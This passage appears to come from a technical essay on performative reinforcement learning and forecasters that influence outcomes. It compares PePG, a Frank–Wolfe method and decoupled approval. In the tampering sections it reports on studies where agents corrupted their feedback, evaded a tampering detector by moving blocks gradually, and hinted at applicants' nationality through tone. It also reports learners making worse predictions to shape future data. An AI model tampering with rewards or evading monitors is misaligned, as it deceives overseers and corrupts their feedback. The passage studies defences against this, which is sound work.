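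In general, the gap is proportional to how strongly the environment responds, so it disappears as the response goes to zero, as Basu and colleagues note. It also grows with 1/(1 − γ)², though they reduce this to the order of 1/(1 − γ) for a special family of environments. Even then, the gap can be large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every policy's total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. A gap of that order could cover much of the difference between the best policy and a poor one. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the response is weak, which is also when the ordinary policy gradient leaves out the least.

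Basu and colleagues tested PePG on a grid of 64 cells, a standard test for performative reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a direction in each cell, and a second agent can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent bases its behaviour on the first agent's whole policy, so a change of policy changes the environment immediately. They compared PePG with two methods that aim for stable policies: RPO-FS, which is Mandal and colleagues' repeated retraining with a limited number of samples, and MDRR, which also reuses data from earlier deployments. The results are averages over 20 runs of 1,000 iterations.

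| Method | Aims for | Final total reward | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PePG | Optimum | about 18 | 11.7 |
| PePG with a bonus for varied actions | Optimum | about 11 | 10.6 |
| MDRR | Stable policy | little improvement | 24.3 |
| RPO-FS | Stable policy | near 0 | 13.0 |

The ranking is clear, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The paper's description of the grid lists only penalties, between 0.01 and 0.5, which can't add up to a positive total. MDRR was also at a disadvantage because its designers built it for environments that change gradually.

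More importantly for forecasting, the comparison does not include an ordinary policy gradient. RPO-FS and MDRR differ from PePG in several ways, including the penalty they need for convergence, so the test can't show how much of PePG's lead came from the two extra terms. A smaller example in the paper uses REINFORCE but doesn't compare it with PePG. In that example, a bank approves applicants above a credit-score threshold, and the average score of future applicants shifts with the approval rate. The bank earns more from a threshold chosen with that shift in mind than from one chosen for the original applicants, which confirms that the two objectives differ.

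Neither test involves a forecaster or a scoring rule. The second agent on the grid has direct access to the policy, but readers usually have to infer a forecaster's habits from its record. Their response would therefore be slower and noisier than the second agent's, and an ordinary policy gradient that counted later scores could account for some of it.

### Comparing whole policies by their results

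Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a model of the response. Their zeroth-order Frank–Wolfe method uses two-point estimates, with whole policies as the things it compares:

1. Pick a random direction in which to change the action probabilities. The changes must sum to zero in each state so that the probabilities still sum to one.
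2. Deploy a policy altered slightly in that direction and another altered in the opposite direction, and measure the total reward of each.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results into a gradient estimate.
4. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated gradient, and move a small fixed fraction of the way towards a policy that nearly always chooses it. Every other action keeps a small minimum probability.

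As with the earlier derivative-free methods, the estimate includes the response to the policy as a whole.

The guarantee is stronger than PePG's because the error can be made arbitrarily small. It requires a bonus for varied actions large enough to outweigh the environment's response, and every policy must visit every state often enough. Under these conditions, any policy at which the full gradient is zero is optimal. Getting within ε of the optimum takes about ε⁻⁴ policy evaluations.

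The experiment had five states and four actions, and each action's reward equalled the probability with which the policy chose it. Both methods started from a uniform policy, which chooses each action a quarter of the time. Repeated retraining stayed there, because every action has a reward of ¼ under that policy and no other policy does better in the environment it produces. The new method moved away from the uniform policy and reached a higher value. Without the bonus, a policy that always chose the same action would receive a reward of 1 per step instead of ¼.

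The full gradient is also zero at the uniform policy. The four actions are interchangeable there, so slightly raising one probability and lowering another gains nothing to first order. The new method can still leave the uniform policy because its step size is fixed however small the estimated gradient is, and tiny numerical differences are enough to determine the direction. The theorem's condition implies that any policy with zero gradient is optimal, but the uniform policy isn't, so the guarantee doesn't cover this experiment. The experiment shows that the method can escape a poor starting point, but gives little evidence about how well it recovers an influence term that REINFORCE misses.

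The method would require too many policy evaluations for most live forecasting. The experiment compared 1,000 pairs of altered policies in each of 401 iterations, or about 800,000 evaluations for a problem with only 15 free probabilities. A simulation can evaluate a policy almost instantly, but a website would have to publish each altered policy's forecasts until its readers had learned what to expect.

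### Whether people respond to one policy or to the mixture

A developer can also switch between policies at random, which makes stability much easier to reach in ordinary performative prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers no-regret algorithms, whose average score comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. It proves that a random mixture of the models such an algorithm produces becomes stable however the data respond, even if the response jumps. In the earlier Covid example, no single forecast was correct, because the authorities imposed distancing whenever the forecast exceeded 50%. If the developer publishes 50% half the time and 51% the other half, there are many cases half the time, and no constant forecast would have scored much better on those outcomes.

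*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this result carries over only in part when actions also affect which state comes next. Mixtures can always reach local stability, which rules out gains from small changes to the policies. But Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture does noticeably worse than some fixed policy would do in the environments the mixture produces. Guaranteeing that no such policy exists requires a limit on how far the transition probabilities can move. Neither kind of stability accounts for how an alternative policy would change its environment, so neither implies a performative optimum.

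Mandal explicitly assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture, not to the mixture itself. For a forecaster, the environment could respond to either. Suppose the concert website chooses with equal probability between a model that always announces 50% and one that always announces 70%. If the website names the model in use and readers know that model's record, m is 50% or 70%. If readers know only the website's overall record, m is 60% whichever model is in use.

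| Readers respond to | Chance after 50% | Chance after 70% | Average scores | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use | 57% | 63% | −0.250 and −0.238 | 0.06 |
| The overall mixture | 59% | 61% | −0.250 and −0.246 | 0.02 |

REINFORCE gives the second estimate, because picking a model at random each week is then just another way to sample a forecast. A website that switches models weekly without telling its readers would therefore miss two-thirds of the gradient, even though it compares whole models. To measure the rest, it would have to keep using each model until readers' habits had adjusted to it.

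## Decoupled approval: a policy gradient that leaves the influence out

When readers respond to a forecaster's habits, the REINFORCE gradient happens to leave out part of the forecaster's influence on the outcome. A developer who wants accurate forecasts may prefer to leave out all of it. One way to do this is to sample two outputs, release one, and reinforce only the other.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed this method for a related problem, in which an agent can tamper with the feedback it learns from (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It can earn higher ratings by being more helpful, or by changing the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

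### One action to take and another to rate

In their setting, a supervisor rates individual actions and takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise its next rating. An ordinary policy gradient uses the rating of the action the agent has just taken. If that action inflated the rating, training reinforces it. Decoupled approval changes one step:

1. Sample an action a from the policy and take it.
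2. Independently sample a second action k from the same policy, and ask the supervisor to rate k.
3. Multiply the rating by ∇log π(k) and update the policy.

Taking a may still corrupt the rating of k. Let δ(k) be the true rating and c the amount that a adds to it. Because a and k are independent, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

and the last factor is zero. The corruption acts as a baseline, adding noise without changing the average direction.

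Suppose a good action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. With an ordinary policy gradient, the good action is rated 1 and the tampering action 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to both ratings. The good action then averages 6 and the tampering action 5, so the agent learns the good action.

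The proof assumes that c is the same whichever action the supervisor rates. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might persuade the supervisor to approve of that same action, which would inflate its rating whenever the agent took it and asked about it in the same step. They suggest that decoupling may still work if the policy rarely chooses such actions.

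### What the tampering experiments found

In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D environment. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The agent received its feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it could push or carry. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval ratings and did not penalize tampering.

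| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which gave the agent no reason to set up opportunities for later tampering. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that gained nothing from tampering. Each result averages only two training runs, but the runs differed by less than 3 percentage points for every method except ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time.

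In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems that satisfied the proof's assumption, the decoupled agent always earned at least 80% of the reward that its approver could earn. The ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them. But decoupling didn't help in a second 3D task, where the approver had learned to avoid tampering. Both agents tampered in 1% of episodes, and the decoupled one earned slightly less, 13.7 compared with 14.4. *REALab* (2020), which describes the 3D platform, acknowledges that tampering is less likely there than in real life, because the platform's feedback blocks are less closely connected to the task than human feedback is.

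### Publishing one forecast and scoring another

Oesterheld and colleagues note that decoupled sampling could put a stop-gradient on a forecast's outcome. For the concert website, this would mean publishing one sampled forecast, x, and keeping a second, independently sampled forecast, z, private. After the concert, training would score z on the outcome and reinforce only z.

Readers' responses do not fit the assumption in the tampering proof. A sell-out adds 2z − 1 to the score of z, so the effect of publishing x depends on which forecast training scores. Independence is still enough to remove the influence term. Once the website has published x, the chance of a sell-out is f(x), and the expected score of z is

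−f(x)(1 − 2z) − z²

Changing z does not change f(x), so the derivative with respect to z is 2(f(x) − z). Averaged over both samples, with a straight-line response, this gives

2(f(m) − m)

which is the accuracy term alone. At m = 60% it is zero. The table shows the average estimates for typical draws, using the same standard deviation of 0.05 and baseline of −0.24 as in the original REINFORCE example.

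| Published x | Scored z | Chance of a sell-out | Average score of z | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.585 | −0.2440 | +0.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.585 | −0.2470 | −0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.615 | −0.2410 | +0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.615 | −0.2380 | +0.04 |

Ordinary REINFORCE scores the published forecast, so it uses only the rows in which x and z match. The estimates in those rows average +0.06, and those in the other two rows average −0.06. Decoupling gives all four rows equal weight, so the estimates average zero.

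Decoupled approval works with a constant baseline, unlike the cancellation among FutureWorld's rollouts. It also removes any reward for shaping readers' habits. The forecast settles at 60% no matter how the total slope of 0.3 is split between the response to this week's number and to the website's usual numbers.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a developer who can differentiate the score directly doesn't need decoupling, because regression already leaves out the influence term. They suggest decoupling for scores that are not differentiable. It would also suit a language model that reasons before it forecasts, since ordinary differentiation cannot pass through the sampled words.

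### Independent samples from the same model

If x and z are correlated, some of the influence term returns. For normally distributed forecasts with correlation ρ, the average update at centre m is

2(f(m) − m) + ρf'(m)(2m − 1)

when f is a straight line. With a correlation of one half, the influence term at 60% is 0.03, and the forecast settles at 62.7%.

A language model could easily produce such a correlation by drawing both forecasts from one chain of reasoning. Reinforcing the reasoning behind a successful z would then also change future values of x. The developer therefore needs a separate, complete rollout for each forecast. The rollouts can share a prompt, because the policy's probabilities already depend on the prompt, but readers must not see z before the outcome.

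Both rollouts should also come from the current model. If an older model publishes the forecasts, the new model learns the sell-out probability that those forecasts produced, just as it would from old records.

The closest recent test shows that feedback from a separate, fixed model is not necessarily independent. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. The data was built so that using nationality would improve the decisions. The model did not learn to use nationality when another language model rated each rewrite without seeing its results and training did not reward the rewrite based on the later decision.

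They then replaced those ratings with the results of passing each rewrite to a frozen decision-maker, an approach they call conceptually related to decoupled approval. The model learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the decision-maker responded to the hints. Here, training reinforced the same rewrite that affected the decision. Decoupled forecasting avoids this by never showing the reinforced forecast to the people who determine the outcome.

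### The cost in data and accuracy

No published experiment appears to have measured how much decoupling hinders a forecaster's training. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their 3D agents for about 100 million steps and compared only their final behaviour, so their results do not show whether decoupling slows learning. They do expect it to make human supervisors' job harder, because supervisors have to judge actions without seeing what those actions would lead to. A scoring rule avoids this difficulty because it can score any forecast once the outcome is known.

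For the concert website, decoupling requires a second rollout but no extra concerts. At 60%, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2, the same as with ordinary REINFORCE. The website can reduce this by scoring many private forecasts on the same outcome, since none of them affected it. With enough private forecasts, the standard deviation falls to 0.98, the same as with regression, and the website needs only about a fifth as many weeks for the same precision.

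The website also gives up the performative optimum, which lowers its expected score by about 0.002 but keeps the forecast accurate. Publishing a random draw around 60% lowers the score by a further 0.001. The website could avoid most of that second loss by publishing the average of several rollouts and scoring separate rollouts.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Decoupling leads a forecaster towards fixed points, including harmful ones. In the bank-run example, a decoupled forecaster that starts at 70% moves to 90%, as it would under regression, and the bank will probably fail.

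The intensive-care example, where a forecast above 70% brings extra care, has no fixed point. If the forecaster's samples have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their centre settles at about 68%. Roughly a third of the forecasts then trigger the extra care, and about 68% of patients die. The forecasts are right on average but misleading for individual patients, whose chance of dying is either 20% or 90%. Decoupling lowers the death rate from the 90% under ordinary REINFORCE, but giving everyone extra care would lower it to 20%.

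### When an outer loop rewards the results

As with regression, a developer who uses decoupled updates can still bring the influence back by choosing among trained models based on their realised scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a small test of this problem for supervised learning.

At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its score is minus the squared error. The best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 lowers the current step's expected score by about 0.25 and raises the next step's by the first number's usual variance. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the learner can raise its long-run score by making a worse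 prediction now.

Models trained with plain gradient updates almost never learned to do this. Each update used only the current error and treated the numbers as fixed, as regression does with a forecast's outcome.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The gradient updates and the scoring formula stayed the same, but with large populations, the learners often made the worse prediction to simplify the next step. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

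The outer loop could favour influence even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues say this is partly because a learner that predicts above 0.5 now probably did so one step ago, so it is already benefiting from an easier task.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of decoupled approval that learns an average rating for each action. As the policy came to favour tampering, the agent more often took the tampering action and asked about it in the same step, even though it sampled the two independently. In the two-action problem with a corruption of 10, 15% of runs mostly favoured the good action. This rose to 98% when they gave more weight to ratings of actions the agent rarely asked about. The decoupled policy gradient does not need this correction because its updates average out the corruption under the current policy at each step.

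The concert website could make the same mistake by pooling its records. Suppose it spends one year using a model that always forecasts 50%, and the next year using a model that always forecasts 70%. Each week's private forecast then equals the published one, and the pooled scores average −0.25 for 50% and −0.238 for 70%. If the website chooses the model with the higher average, it rewards the second model for its influence on ticket sales.

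Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in their test by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from any change the first had caused. This brought failures close to the level of plain gradient training. It did not work in their simulated news recommender, where the copies started with the same users but drifted apart during training.

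A forecasting website can more simply compare candidate models on the same concerts. Suppose one model forecasts 60% and another 65%. If each publishes its own forecasts, the 65% model wins, with an average score of −0.238 against −0.24. On shared concerts, the 60% model wins whichever forecast the website publishes, scoring −0.24 against −0.2425 if readers see 60%, and −0.237 against −0.238 if they see 65%.
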